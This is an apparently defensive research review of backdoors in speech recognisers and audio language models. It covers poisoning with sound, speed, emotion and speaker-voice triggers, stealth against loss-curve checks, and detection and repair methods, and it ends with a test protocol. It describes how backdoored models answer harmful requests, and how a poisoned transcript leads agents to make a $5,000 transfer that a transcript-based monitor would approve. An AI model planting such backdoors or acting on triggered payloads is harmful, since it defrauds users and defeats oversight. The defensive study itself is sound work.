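In *Hidden in Plain Sound*, Bartolini, Stoyanov and Giaretta (2024) tested sounds as triggers on the smallest version of Whisper, which they had fine-tuned to take spoken commands for a robot vehicle. They poisoned 0.5% to 5% of the training recordings by adding a finger snap, a car horn, a forklift's reversing alarm or the noise of a hydraulic lift before or after the speech, and adding a command such as "Move forward and stop" to the transcript. At 5%, the attack success rate was about 90% when the sound came before or after the speech. The poisoning changed the share of wrongly transcribed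 words on clean commands by less than half a percentage point.

Their filter used Silero VAD, a small open-source model, in four steps:

1. Lower the volume of the recording. This reduced the scores that Silero gave to other sounds but hardly affected its scores for speech.
2. Split the recording into chunks of 512 or 1,024 samples, which last 32 or 64 milliseconds.
3. Score how likely each chunk is to contain speech, taking the earlier chunks into account.
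4. Discard the chunks below a threshold, join the others and restore the volume.

The filter almost eliminated attacks that used the finger snap or the hydraulic lift. It did worse when the horn or alarm came straight after speech, or when people were talking in the background. In the worst case, a car horn after a command, the attack success rate fell only from about 90% to 60%. Bartolini and colleagues suspect this happens because Silero relies on earlier chunks, so a long spoken sentence may raise the score of a short sound that follows it.

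These figures are averages over several settings. Stricter thresholds removed more of the triggers but can also cut quiet words, so an operator should measure transcription errors with the filter on. The filter is also unsuitable for an audio language model that has to describe sounds, since it would remove sounds a user might ask about, such as a dog barking.

### Five triggers in audio language models

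The most direct evidence on audio language models comes from *Hidden in the Noise*, in which Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) backdoored Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o. Each backdoored model was meant to answer a harmful spoken request when the recording contained the trigger and refuse it otherwise.

The researchers built a benchmark, AudioSafe, with 2,000 items in nine categories, including fraud, malware and physical harm. They put the trigger into 5% of its training data, at most 100 recordings, and replaced the refusals with harmful answers. They also added 1,000 ordinary conversations to keep the models useful. The table gives averages over the three models on AudioSafe and on AdvBench, an existing set of harmful requests.

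| Trigger | AudioSafe, attack success rate | AudioSafe, untriggered requests refused | AdvBench, attack success rate | AdvBench, untriggered requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 100% | 100% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Emotion | 100% | 99.3% | 98.0% | 98.4% |
| Noise | 88.7% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| Accent | 51.1% | 98.9% | 53.0% | 54.7% |
| Volume | 4.9% | 89.6% | 6.7% | 70.3% |

Speed, emotion and noise triggers also worked on two other benchmarks, with average attack success rates between 90% and 100%. Emotion needed the least poisoned data, and its success rate passed 90% on every model with 3% of the training data poisoned.

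The success of the accent trigger varied by model and benchmark. On AudioSafe, the attack success rate was 78.2% for MiniCPM-o, 40.7% for Qwen2.5-Omni and 34.3% for Qwen2-Audio. On AdvBench, the models answered 53.0% of the accented requests, but they also failed to refuse 45.3% of the requests without the accent. Some of those failures may have been irrelevant replies rather than harmful ones. Even so, an ordinary safety test would have led a buyer to reject these models, so the 53.0% is not evidence of a well-hidden backdoor.

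A tester can look for such backdoors by playing the same harmful requests at several speeds and in several accents and emotional tones, then comparing how often the model refuses. At the average success rate for accent triggers on AudioSafe, five requests in the right accent would have about a 97% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. But it is unclear how closely the tester's speed or accent has to match the attacker's.

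The tester should also play the altered requests to a model from another source, because unusual speech may weaken refusals in a clean model too. The main results of *Hidden in the Noise* do not include this comparison. The near-perfect rates for speed and emotion probably come from the poisoning, but the study does not show how much a clean model's refusals would have changed.

### Why volume may have failed

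On AudioSafe, attacks that used volume as the trigger never had a success rate above 6.2% on any of the three models, no matter how much of the data the researchers poisoned. Lin and colleagues suggest that current audio encoders are not very sensitive to loudness, but they did not measure how the encoders respond to it.

One possible reason is that many audio systems set every recording to the same level before processing it. Suppose the software divides a recording by its own overall loudness, written ‖*A*‖. If an attacker multiplies the volume by *α*, the result is

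*αA*(*t*) / ‖*αA*‖ = *A*(*t*) / ‖*A*‖,

so *α* cancels out, and the model receives the same input as before.

Tests on smaller speech models provide some evidence for this. *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared its own detector with SCALE-UP, which looks for triggers by changing a recording's volume. SCALE-UP did no better than chance (an AUROC of about 50%) on models that normalised each recording, but its AUROC exceeded 98% on one that did not. Neither study checked whether the three audio language models normalise their input this way, so for them the explanation is conjecture.

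After training on volume triggers, the models refused only 70.3% of untriggered requests on AdvBench. This fall in normal refusals fits the same explanation. If a model cannot tell a louder request from an ordinary one, the poisoned examples teach it to answer some harmful requests, which would weaken its refusals in general. Measuring how much each encoder's output changes with volume would help test this explanation.

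If volume does turn out to work as a trigger in some model, normalising the loudness would be an easy defence. But it would remove only a uniform change in volume across the whole recording, and it would not stop triggers based on speed or emotion.

### What similar loss curves show about stealth

Lin and colleagues also argue that their attack is hard to notice during training. They compared the training loss with that of a model trained on clean data, and plotted curves that look much alike. At each step *t*, they calculated the difference

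*D*(*t*) = loss with poisoned data − loss with clean data,

and reported its variance and its coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the size of the mean. They treat low values of both as evidence of stealth.

However, both numbers measure how much the difference fluctuates, not how large it is. If the poisoned run's loss were exactly 1 lower at every step, the gap would be obvious on a graph, yet both numbers would be zero. Dividing the standard deviation by the coefficient of variation gives the size of the average gap. For MiniCPM-o with the noise trigger, the reported values imply

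√0.0233 / 0.121 ≈ 1.26,

compared with about 0.03 for the same model with the volume trigger. If the published values are right, the two curves were not equally close in every experiment.

Even identical loss curves would only show that a developer can't recognise the attack from the average loss. If 5% of the examples are poisoned, a loss 1 point higher on each of them would raise the average by only 0.05, and a developer would not normally have a clean run for comparison. In the *SilentCall* experiments, models with very different attack success rates likewise had nearly equal final losses.

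The poisoned examples may still be easy to find in the data, even if the curves are similar. In *Hidden in the Noise*, each one pairs a harmful request with an answer that a safe model would not give, so a developer could transcribe the recordings and search for such pairs without knowing the trigger. This should work well against that attack, but not against a payload that looks like a normal answer.

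### Filtering the sound and mixing the weights

The researchers tried two defences on their backdoored models, voice-activity filtering (again with Silero) and Fine-Mixing. Fine-Mixing combines the suspect model's weights with those of a clean model, so it requires a clean copy. The table shows average attack success rates on the three models.

| Trigger | No defence | Voice-activity filtering | Fine-Mixing |
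|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 100% | 83.3% | 60.7% |
| Emotion | 100% | 76.3% | 1.6% |
| Noise | 88.7% | 1.3% | 30.9% |
| Accent | 51.1% | 41.7% | 33.8% |
| Volume | 4.9% | 4.5% | 0% |

Filtering almost eliminated the noise attack, and the models still refused 99.8% of untriggered harmful requests. Filtering did much less against the speed and emotion attacks. On Qwen2-Audio, their success rates fell to 55% and 35% respectively, but on the other two models both stayed at 95% or more. Removing pauses changes the rhythm of speech, which may have disrupted the triggers in Qwen2-Audio, but the researchers did not test this.

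The emotion result also shows why a defender should treat an emotional trigger as altered speech. Lin and colleagues class emotion as an added signal in their formulas, but an angry voice differs from a calm one in pitch, timing and stress, and the filter removed little.

Silero worked better against noise here than against the car horn in Bartolini and colleagues' tests. This is surprising if the noise continued during speech, because a filter that removes whole chunks of audio would leave the noise under the words. Perhaps the models had learned to react to the noise between words, or the two teams used different settings. The reduction to 1.3% may therefore not hold for every background sound.

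The averages for Fine-Mixing are more misleading because the method ruined Qwen2.5-Omni. Afterwards, the model refused at most 13.2% of untriggered harmful requests for four of the five triggers, and 22% for the volume trigger. According to Lin and colleagues, it produced hallucinations and irrelevant replies. Such a model rarely gives a harmful answer, so its low attack success rate does not mean that Fine-Mixing repaired it.

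On MiniCPM-o, Fine-Mixing removed the emotion backdoor but left attack success rates of 94.2% for the speed trigger and 92.8% for noise. It worked best on Qwen2-Audio, where the emotion and noise triggers never succeeded and the model lost none of its normal refusals, but the speed trigger still worked 65% of the time. Anyone using this defence therefore has to test each repaired model for both the backdoor and its ordinary behaviour.

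### A siren that disables a speech encoder

Many speech systems use an acoustic foundation model, an encoder already trained on a large collection of recordings. Developers download it and fine-tune it for a task such as transcription or speaker identification. *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (Yun, Ronen and Sharif, October 2026) describes FAB, an attack on such encoders.

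The backdoored encoder stops giving useful information when a chosen sound is present. The payload can't be a particular word or tool call, because the attacker publishes the encoder without knowing what developers will use it for. For recordings with the sound, the attacker trains the encoder to push the output of one internal layer towards the same fixed list of numbers, whatever the person says. For recordings without it, the attacker trains the encoder to keep working normally. The sound starts at a random point in each training recording, so an attacker doesn't have to time it when playing it later.

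The researchers tested two encoders, HuBERT and WavLM, on nine tasks, using a siren, a barking dog, a flute and an oboe as triggers. The table gives some results for HuBERT with the siren, after fine-tuning for each task. The speech had ten times the power of the siren.

| Task and measure | Clean encoder, no siren | Clean encoder, siren | Backdoored encoder, no siren | Backdoored encoder, siren |
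|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription, word error rate | 11.4% | 14.4% | 11.4% | 98.4% |
| Keyword recognition, accuracy | 95.7% | 93.3% | 94.3% | 28.0% |
| Recognising the user's intent, accuracy | 98.1% | 95.5% | 98.2% | 6.6% |
| Speaker identification, accuracy | 81.9% | 79.1% | 76.9% | 0.7% |
| Emotion recognition, accuracy | 62.0% | 61.2% | 61.3% | 34.7% |

The siren had little effect on the clean encoder, so most of the damage came from the backdoor. Yun and colleagues' conclusion that the backdoor preserves normal performance holds for most of these tasks, but speaker identification without the trigger fell by 5 percentage points with the siren backdoor and by nearly 12 with the dog-bark backdoor. A developer who fine-tuned both the suspect encoder and an official copy might notice that loss.

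The attack also worked when the sounds were played aloud. The researchers played speech from one loudspeaker and the siren, at a similar loudness, from another, each a metre from a laptop's microphone. The backdoored transcription model got 82.7% of words wrong, compared with 16.6% without the siren. The clean model's error also rose, from 15.3% to 24.8%, so the siren was more disruptive in a real room than in the digital test.

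Testing ordinary sounds one at a time may not reveal a backdoor triggered by a sequence of sounds. In one experiment, the trigger was a beep followed by a bark, which raised the word error rate to 81.9%. With either sound alone, or with both in the wrong order, the rate stayed below 15%.

Yun and colleagues then tested three defences, all on transcription:

- Pruning removes parts of the network that the trigger activates most. Removing 60% reduced the word error rate with the siren from 98.4% to 37.3%, but doubled it without the siren, from 11.4% to 23.4%.
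- Input filtering deletes a fixed share of the short frames that make up a recording. At 40%, the word error rate was 83.2% without the siren and still 99.7% with it.
- Longer fine-tuning of the whole network worked best. With at least 80 hours of transcribed speech, the word error rate with the siren fell below 20%.

The backdoor had survived the researchers' normal fine-tuning on 10 hours of speech. The longer fine-tuning took about 12.8 times as much training. That may be practical for a company building a transcription system, but Yun and colleagues point out that other tasks rarely have so much labelled data. Using twice as much data to plant the backdoor made it harder to remove with moderate fine-tuning, but 80 hours or more still weakened it.

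Yun and colleagues did not test Silero. The input filter in this test deleted frames without trying to identify speech, so its failure does not show how well Silero would work. Silero might remove a siren that sounds during a pause, but would probably keep the chunks where the siren and speech overlap.

HuBERT and WavLM are encoders, not audio language models, and none of the nine tasks involved following spoken instructions. A similar encoder can form the first stage of an audio language model, but whether the backdoor would survive there may depend on which component stores it. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) examines this question.

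### Disturbing a recording to expose its trigger

STEP, which Wang and colleagues published in March 2026, can detect both added sounds and altered speech. It makes changed copies of the recording and checks how often the model's answer changes, rather than cleaning the recording. It therefore needs only the model's answers and some recordings known to be clean.

The method uses two kinds of disturbance because triggers can fail in opposite ways. A loud tone may control the model's answer even after someone mixes another voice into the recording, so the answer is unusually stable. A trigger based on a room's echo may stop working after a small acoustic change that would not affect normal speech, so the answer is unusually fragile. For each new recording *x*, STEP works as follows:

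1. It records the model's answer to the original, such as a speaker's name.
2. It makes 11 copies that keep the speech understandable, for example by adding noise, changing the speed slightly or adding an echo. It notes for each copy whether the answer changes.
3. It mixes *x* with other recordings, using *αx* + (1 − *α*)*x*_other. It does this five times at each of three values of *α* and calculates how often the answer changes at each value.
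4. Two anomaly detectors, trained only on clean recordings, score how unusual the two sets of results are.
5. It combines the scores and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold.

With *s*_P for the score from step 2 and *s*_B for the score from step 3, both on a scale from 0 to 1, the total is

*s* = (1 − *β*)*s*_P + *βs*_B,  *β* = (1/*σ*²_B) / (1/*σ*²_P + 1/*σ*²_B),

where *σ*²_P and *σ*²_B are the variances of the two scores on clean recordings. The score that varies less on clean speech therefore counts for more. The 11 distorted copies and 15 mixtures require 26 extra queries for every recording.

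The main test used seven backdoors, all with attack success rates above 95%, on a model that identifies 251 speakers. The table compares STEP with STRIP, an older method that only mixes inputs and needs the model's probabilities as well as its answers. The equal error rate is the detector's error rate at the threshold where the share of triggered recordings it misses equals the share of clean recordings it wrongly flags.

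| Trigger | STRIP, AUROC | STEP, AUROC | STEP, equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audible tone | 99.97% | 99.97% | 0.51% |
| Inaudible tone | 99.97% | 100% | 0.06% |
| Environmental sound | 100% | 99.85% | 0.31% |
| Raised pitch with a hidden tone | 91.61% | 97.34% | 8.47% |
| Audio effects | 88.42% | 94.96% | 8.13% |
| Emotion | 76.56% | 97.65% | 6.78% |
| Room echo | 76.23% | 95.67% | 7.53% |
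| Average | 90.39% | 97.92% | 4.54% |

STRIP detects added-sound triggers as well as STEP does, but it does much worse on emotion and room-echo triggers. When Wang and colleagues ran STEP on emotion triggers using only its mixtures, the AUROC was 56.61%, little better than chance. Using only the distorted copies, it was 94.37%. This supports their explanation that some triggers are fragile rather than unusually stable.

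STEP's average equal error rate of 4.54% may still be too high for a busy service, because STEP would wrongly flag about 45 in every 1,000 clean recordings. If triggers were rare, most alarms would be false, as with the model scanners.

The researchers also poisoned 20% of the training data, far more than Koffas and colleagues or Lin and colleagues did. A backdoor planted with fewer poisoned examples might respond differently to the disturbances, but the researchers did not test this.

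STEP also worked on other speech models. Its AUROC was 98.32% on a second type of speaker-identification network and 97.5% on the first type when used to recognise spoken commands. On two simpler command recognisers, its AUROC fell to 92.6% and 91.5%, with equal error rates of 10.6% and 11.7%. Its AUROC was 99.8% on a system that checks whether speakers are who they claim to be, but the only trigger in that test was a fixed tone.

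In a further test, the researchers played 180 triggered recordings in a meeting room and recorded them on three phones. About 175 of these set off their backdoors, and STEP detected all of those. The researchers did not report results for clean recordings played in the same room, so the test does not provide a false alarm rate for real use. The room might also make clean speech look unusual to a detector trained on the original files.

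Wang and colleagues tested STEP only on classifiers and speaker verification, not on audio language models or full transcription. Classifiers choose a label from a fixed list and speaker verification gives a yes or no, so a changed answer is easy to detect. Meaningful changes are harder to identify in a transcript, which may change by one harmless word, or in the output of an audio language model, which can express the same answer in many ways. The researchers suggest measuring how similar two transcripts are, but leave this for later work. *SpeechGuard* (2026), a study of a runtime defence for speech recognition, also describes a lack of defences in this area, and likewise defines the task as choosing one label from a fixed list.

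STEP might be easier to adapt to the backdoors in *Hidden in the Noise*, because each response can count as either a refusal or an answer. If a model answers a harmful request at one speed but refuses slightly faster and slower copies, the request is worth checking. An operator would have to turn off random sampling, so the decision does not change by chance, and block tool calls in the 26 extra runs, so a test copy cannot send a payment. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker who knows about STEP might design a trigger to avoid it, and they have not tested it against one.

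## A speaker's own voice as the trigger

STEP and the audio filters look for something unusual in a recording. Krčo and colleagues built backdoors triggered by ordinary speech from one chosen person, so the recording contains nothing unusual.

A speaker-activated backdoor, as the researchers call it, is triggered when the target talks to the model. Most other acoustic triggers, such as a siren or a faster speaking rate, require the attacker to play a sound near the victim's microphone or alter the recording. To plant a speaker-activated backdoor, the attacker has to tamper with the model during fine-tuning, for instance as a dishonest supplier or an insider, and needs some recordings of the target. Two minutes of real speech, supplemented with cloned speech, were enough, so anyone who has given a recorded interview could be a target.

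When the trigger is the speaker's own voice, an input filter has no added sound to remove, and a voice-activity filter is designed to keep speech. A transcript may contain the payload, but it does not show that the voice caused it. The attacker has less control, however, because the payload appears only if the target uses the system, and it may also appear for people who sound similar.

### Why a recogniser can respond to one voice

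Speech recognisers retain information about the speaker, even though they should write the same words whoever says them. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Timbre Hide?*, tested this on an ordinary Whisper model. They averaged the activity of each encoder layer over a recording and trained a simple classifier to identify which of 20 people was speaking. It was right 97.5% of the time at the best layer and 92.0% at the last, compared with 5% for guessing. According to *Beyond Decodability* (2026), training for transcription makes speakers harder to identify from a speech model's later layers, but a classifier still beats the baseline at every layer.

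Other personal traits are also easy to detect. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) distinguished four accents with 97.0% accuracy from one layer of a larger Whisper encoder. The audio language model Qwen2-Audio uses the same encoder.

A model can contain information that doesn't affect its output. The attacker's training connects that information to the output, and Krčo and colleagues did this in two phases. They first made differences between speakers more prominent inside the model, then trained it to produce the payload for one voice and normal transcripts for other people. For comparison, they trained another model for the same number of steps without the first phase.

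A linear probe on the last encoder layer could distinguish the target from other speakers with about 98% accuracy in both models. But the target's identity was much more prominent after two-phase training. The researchers looked at the direction along which the encoder's output varied most between recordings. Whether the target was speaking explained 72% of the variation along that direction in the two-phase model and less than 1% in the other.

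They then used activation patching, which copies internal activity from one model into another while both process the same recording. They chose 16 clips of the target for which only the two-phase model produced the payload. Copying the activity of a single late encoder layer from that model into the one-phase model made the one-phase model produce the payload on 12 of the 16. Copying the activity of any layer from the seventh onward in the opposite direction stopped the two-phase model from producing it.

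This is good evidence that the encoder's output helps cause the payload, although 16 clips from one pair of models is a small sample. The receiving model had learned to write the payload, so the test does not show that the same signal would affect a clean model. A copied layer also carries the words and the sound of the room, so patching alone cannot show that the payload depends on the speaker's identity.

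A test for such backdoors that measures how strongly speaker identity dominates the encoder would probably miss the one-phase model, whose attack success rate of 84.9% was about the same as the two-phase model's 83.5% in this comparison. The test could also flag models without a backdoor, because the separation between speakers was already present after the first phase, before the researchers added any payload.

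### Success rates for five voices

In the main experiment, the payload replaced the whole transcript with a fixed phrase. The table gives results for the voice that worked best, tested on recording sessions held out of training. The ± figures are standard deviations across three training runs. FLEURS is the speech benchmark mentioned earlier, which was not used in training.

| Model | Attack success rate | Untriggered firing rate, other celebrities | Untriggered firing rate, FLEURS | Word error rate on FLEURS, original → backdoored |
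|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 90.2% ± 14.3 | 1.7% | 0% | 6.7% → 13.2% |
| Parakeet | 97.0% ± 1.3 | 0% | 0% | 9.2% → 10.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4% ± 13.7 | 3.8% | 26.1% | 5.9% → 30.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 92.4% ± 5.4 | 3.8% | 19.5% | 9.9% → 26.3% |

Results for Whisper-medium were uneven across the three runs. A mean of 90.2% with that standard deviation implies that the weakest run succeeded on only about 74% of clips.

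The attack was less successful when four other speakers' voices served as triggers. On Whisper-medium, the average success rate for these speakers ranged from 49.9% to 67.7%, while Whisper-large averaged 86.8% across the four. The gap between the main voice and the others was larger for the audio language models. Qwen2.5-Omni 7B responded to the main voice 92.4% of the time, but to the other four between 3.8% and 43.1% of the time. All five speakers were celebrities from one collection of recordings, so it is unclear where an ordinary employee's voice would fall in this range.

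The backdoor usually still worked with background noise or moderate echo, with average success rates of 81.4% and 83.5% respectively on Whisper-medium. When the researchers limited the sound to telephone frequencies, the average fell to 53.2%, with a standard deviation of 49.0 points across three models. Since rates must lie between 0 and 100%, the backdoor must have worked almost every time in one model, on about 60% of clips in another and almost never in the third.

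One explanation is that each training run relied on different features of the voice. A telephone channel removes everything above 3,400 Hz, and Zhou and colleagues identified 89.3% of recordings from 100 English speakers using only the 4,000–8,000 Hz band. They did slightly better (92.1%) with the 1,000–4,000 Hz band, most of which a telephone keeps. A buyer should therefore test a voice agent through the same microphones and phone lines its users will have.

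### What a tester might notice

The leaks in the Qwen models are easy to find if someone reads the transcripts. At a rate of 19.5%, 20 FLEURS clips would have about a 99% chance of showing the fixed phrase at least once. The leaks also explain most of the rise in word errors. Replacing a transcript with an unrelated phrase makes nearly every word wrong, so for the 3B model the expected error rate is roughly

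0.261 × 100% + 0.739 × 5.9% ≈ 30.5%,

close to the measured 30.9%.

A buyer who tested the 7B model only on LibriSpeech, which the researchers had used in training, would miss the problem, as with the 3B model described earlier. The 7B model never produced the phrase on LibriSpeech, and its word error rate fell from 5.8% to 1.9%, so it would have seemed better than the original. A dishonest supplier could do the same with whichever benchmark buyers prefer.

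Whisper-medium's word error rate on FLEURS nearly doubled without any leaked payloads. That would justify a closer look but does not prove the model has a backdoor. Krčo and colleagues compared their models with the untouched originals, not with copies fine-tuned on clean speech, so some of the increase may come from ordinary fine-tuning. Parakeet's error rate rose by only 1.1 percentage points, which few buyers would question.

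People who sound like the target can also reveal the backdoor by setting it off. For each target, the researchers tested 16 similar speakers with 20 clips each. When one voice was the target, Whisper-medium produced the payload on 10.9% of these clips, and 10 of the 16 speakers set it off at least once, but with another target it almost never did. On Whisper-large, the false triggers sometimes came mostly from a few people. For the main target voice, two people caused all 22 false triggers among speakers with the same accent, setting off the backdoor on about half of their clips.

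A tester is more likely to find a backdoor triggered by a speaker's voice by testing many people briefly than by testing a few people at length. Suppose one person in 100 sets off the backdoor by accident, on 55% of their clips. A tester with 1,500 clips has about a 95% chance of finding it with five clips from each of 300 people, but only a 14% chance with 100 clips from each of 15 people.

In another experiment, the model added or removed the word "not" in the target's sentences and transcribed the rest. This is harder to spot than a fixed phrase, because one wrong word can reverse the meaning of an instruction without looking strange. The attack worked on 35.0% of suitable clips, while the original model made the same edits by accident on 3.4%. But the model's word error rate on FLEURS rose from 6.7% to 19.7%, so this backdoor harmed normal transcription much more than the fixed-phrase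 backdoor did.

### From speech to a bank transfer

A compromised speech recogniser can also lead an uncompromised agent to do harm. Krčo and colleagues trained Whisper-medium and Qwen2.5-Omni 3B to add a request for a $5,000 transfer to the transcript of whatever the target speaker said. They passed these transcripts to four uncompromised agents with access to a simulated bank, and software checked whether each agent made the transfer.

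Whisper-medium inserted the request into 93.2% of the target's transcripts and 1.7% of other people's. Qwen inserted it into 77.4% and 3.3%. The published payment rates cover only transcripts that contained the request, so estimating the risk for each thing the target says means multiplying the two rates:

P(transfer) = P(request inserted) × P(transfer, given that the request was inserted).

| Agent | Pays if inserted, Whisper-medium | Overall, Whisper-medium | Pays if inserted, Qwen | Overall, Qwen |
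|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 47.9% | 45% | 48.9% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 57.3% | 53% | 94.8% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet | 70.8% | 66% | 70.8% | 55% |
| Claude Opus | 82.3% | 77% | 76.0% | 59% |

Even at a 45% chance per request, five requests from the target would have about a 95% chance of causing at least one transfer, if the outcomes are independent.

These are rough estimates because each payment rate comes from at most 96 transcripts. GPT-4o's payment rate with Whisper-medium had a standard deviation of 40.7 points, which implies that GPT-4o paid less than 20% of the time with transcripts from one training run and more than 80% of the time with those from another. The paper's abstract also gives different figures, with insertion in 96.9% of transcripts and payment in up to 87.5% of cases, whereas the highest payment rate in the detailed results is 94.8%.

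According to Help Net Security's *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000* (2026), the agents acted on the inserted request because it arrived as part of the user's own message and nothing distinguished it from a real request. Defences that train an agent to distrust instructions in web pages or documents would probably not help, because the agent is supposed to follow its user. A monitor that checks whether the user requested each tool call would also approve the transfer if it relied on the same transcript.

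### Retraining the model or disguising the voice

Clean fine-tuning, which is further training on correctly transcribed speech, was the most effective defence for Whisper-medium. The researchers tested it on two trigger voices, with initial attack success rates of 55.4% and 66.4%. Fine-tuning on other people's speech lowered the rates to between 0% and 2.3%, so the user did not need to know whose voice was the trigger.

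Further training was less effective on Qwen2.5-Omni 3B. Training on VoxPopuli, a collection of speeches from the European Parliament, reduced the rate from 41.8% to 19.2% for one voice and only from 50.9% to 45.7% for the other. Training on recordings of other celebrities reduced the rates to 2.8% and 30.2%. The backdoor disappeared for both voices only when the training data included correctly transcribed speech from the target speaker. An organisation that fine-tunes such a model could therefore include correctly transcribed recordings of the people an attacker would most likely choose, such as executives, but two voices are too few to show that this always works.

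Voice anonymisation changes how a person sounds before the recording reaches the model. Krčo and colleagues tried two methods on the same two voices. The first shifts the frequencies that give a voice its character but keeps the speaker's rhythm and intonation. It reduced the attack success rate to between 3.4% and 12.9%. The second regenerates the speech in a different voice, which reduced the rate to below 1%. Neither method was reliable against an attacker who had prepared for it.

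Privacy research gives another reason for caution, because an anonymised voice that sounds different to a listener may still be recognisable to a model. Researchers measure anonymisers by the equal error rate of speaker-recognition software, where 50% is no better than chance. *The VoicePrivacy 2024 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2024) lists six standard anonymisers, whose equal error rates for one set of male voices ranged from 2% to 33%, compared with 0.9% for the original recordings. In Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2025), *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge*, the best recognition systems reduced the equal error rates of anonymised speech by 25% to 44% relative to a baseline. A cut of that size would lower a 33% rate to between 18% and 25%.

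The loss of accuracy from anonymising speech can be small. With the anonymiser in *NPU-NTU System for Voice Privacy 2024 Challenge* (2024), the word error rate on test recordings rose from 1.85% to 2.66%. But anonymisation is unsuitable for a system that has to verify who is speaking.

### Comparing two recognisers

A tester can give the same recording to the suspect recogniser and an independent one, which is unlikely to have the same backdoor, and compare their transcripts. *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (Zeng, Su and colleagues, 2018) used this idea to detect recordings altered to fool one recogniser. It converted each transcript into a code for how it sounds, so that different spellings of similar sounds would match, and measured how similar the codes were.

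With Amazon Transcribe as the only second recogniser, the detector caught 99.7% of altered recordings and wrongly flagged 0.25% of normal ones. With three extra recognisers, the false alarm rate fell to 0.04%. But when the second recogniser made many mistakes on normal speech, fewer than 80% of the detector's verdicts were correct.

Zeng and colleagues did not test backdoors. Their overall similarity score should detect a payload that replaces the whole transcript, but it is less suited to small changes. If the model adds "not" to a 20-word sentence, the two transcripts differ by one word in 21, or about 5%. Krčo and colleagues found a word error rate of about 11% between two clean Whisper models on the celebrity recordings, so a score that treats all words equally would miss the change. It would be better to align the two transcripts and check for differences in negations, amounts, names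 and instructions.

Speech recognisers without a backdoor also invent text. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) collected 3,611 recordings from company earnings calls and found invented words in 21% to 44% of the transcripts, depending on the recogniser. These rates are high because they chose difficult recordings on which the recognisers disagreed. On average, a recogniser's ten most common inventions made up 55% of its total, and many were short phrases such as "thank you" and "okay". A tester can give these common inventions less weight. A payment request that appears repeatedly in clear recordings of one person is much more suspicious.

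The second recogniser should come from a different supplier. Comparing against the official, unmodified version of the same model can also show what fine-tuning has changed, but that version may share a backdoor that was present from the start.

An audio language model may not produce a transcript, but the tester can transcribe the recording with a separate speech recogniser and check whether the words justify the model's tool call.

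### A test protocol

These results suggest the following procedure for a speech model that someone else has trained. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. **List the likely targets.** Record everyone whose spoken requests can move money, change access rights or release private data. Add a large and varied group of other speakers, including some who sound like the people on the list.
2. **Use new recordings.** Make them with the equipment that the system will use, and keep them out of any fine-tuning. A model that has trained on a recording may have learned its correct transcript.
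3. **Record enough speech from each likely target.** If the payload appears on half of a person's clips, five clips have a 97% chance of revealing it. At 3.8%, the lowest success rate in the study, a 95% chance takes 78 clips, or about 13 minutes of speech at ten seconds each.
4. **Compare the transcripts.** Run every clip through the suspect model and an independent recogniser, then check the important differences against the recording.
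5. **Change only the speaker.** If something strange appears for one person, ask several others to read the same words. If it happens only with the first person's voice, do not deploy the model.
6. **Test the whole agent.** Connect the speech model to a copy of the agent with invented accounts, and log every tool call.
7. **Confirm important actions another way.** Show the recipient and amount on a screen and require the user to approve them there.

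The final step protects against backdoors that the tests missed, but only if the confirmation does not pass through the same speech model. If the agent asks aloud whether to send $5,000 and the user says "I did not ask for that", a backdoored recogniser could delete the "not" and turn the refusal into approval.

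## Removing a backdoor by retraining or replacing parts

Once tests reveal a strange tool call or a transcript that doesn't match its recording, the organisation can discard the model, retrain it on clean data, train it to resist the internal effects of an unknown trigger, or replace only the component that seems to contain the backdoor.

| Choice | Main cost | What the owner needs | How it can fail |
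|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the model | repeating the fine-tuning and approval | a model from an independent source | the backdoor was in the memory or a tool |
| Retrain on clean data | training time and examples of real work | data the attacker could not have altered | the data never contains the trigger, so the backdoor survives |
| Train against internal changes | training time and careful tuning | the weights and a rough description of the payload | the payload is one the owner did not think to describe |
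| Replace a component | retraining the parts connected to it | a clean version of that component | the backdoor was in another component |

Discarding the model is the safest way to remove a backdoor in its weights, because it does not depend on a repair working. But the new model will read the same memory and load the same skills as the old one. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that replacing only the model leaves a malicious skill in place, and that restoring a backup can bring back a dormant rule.

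### How to tell whether a repair worked

An owner who knows the trigger can test the repaired model by adding the trigger to varied requests. If 300 such requests never produce the payload, the true attack success rate is below about 1%, at 95% confidence. Without knowing the trigger, the owner cannot measure that rate. Good results on ordinary requests are little evidence that the repair worked, because the model gave good results before the repair too.

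One indirect test is to plant a harmless backdoor with a known trigger in a copy of the model, apply the same repair and check that the known backdoor disappears. Experiments by Huang and colleagues on agents with several backdoors suggest how far to trust this. When they trained away one backdoor whose trigger they knew, it always disappeared, but 8 of the 60 other backdoors in the same agents did not. Suppose an owner thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has an unknown backdoor, and the repair fails to remove such backdoors at that rate. The chance that the repaired model still has one is

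0.5 × (8/60) / (0.5 × (8/60) + 0.5) ≈ 12%.

An owner might accept that risk for an agent that drafts text for a person to check, but not for one that makes payments.

### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

Huang and colleagues used the agents described earlier, whose triggers included a town, a language and a block of network addresses. They did not test plain retraining on clean data. Their method has two steps:

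1. The defender plants a second backdoor, with a trigger and payload of their own choosing.
2. The defender trains the second backdoor away, using examples in which its trigger appears and the agent behaves normally.

The defender never learns the original trigger but hopes this training will remove the original backdoor as a side effect. The researchers tried the first step on 115 pairs of backdoors, and the second backdoor was successfully planted in 100 of them. The table shows the state of the original backdoor after that step.

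| Original backdoor after the first step | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Trigger still recognised, original payload gone ("rerouted") | 19 |
| Partly working | 10 |
| Still working | 15 |

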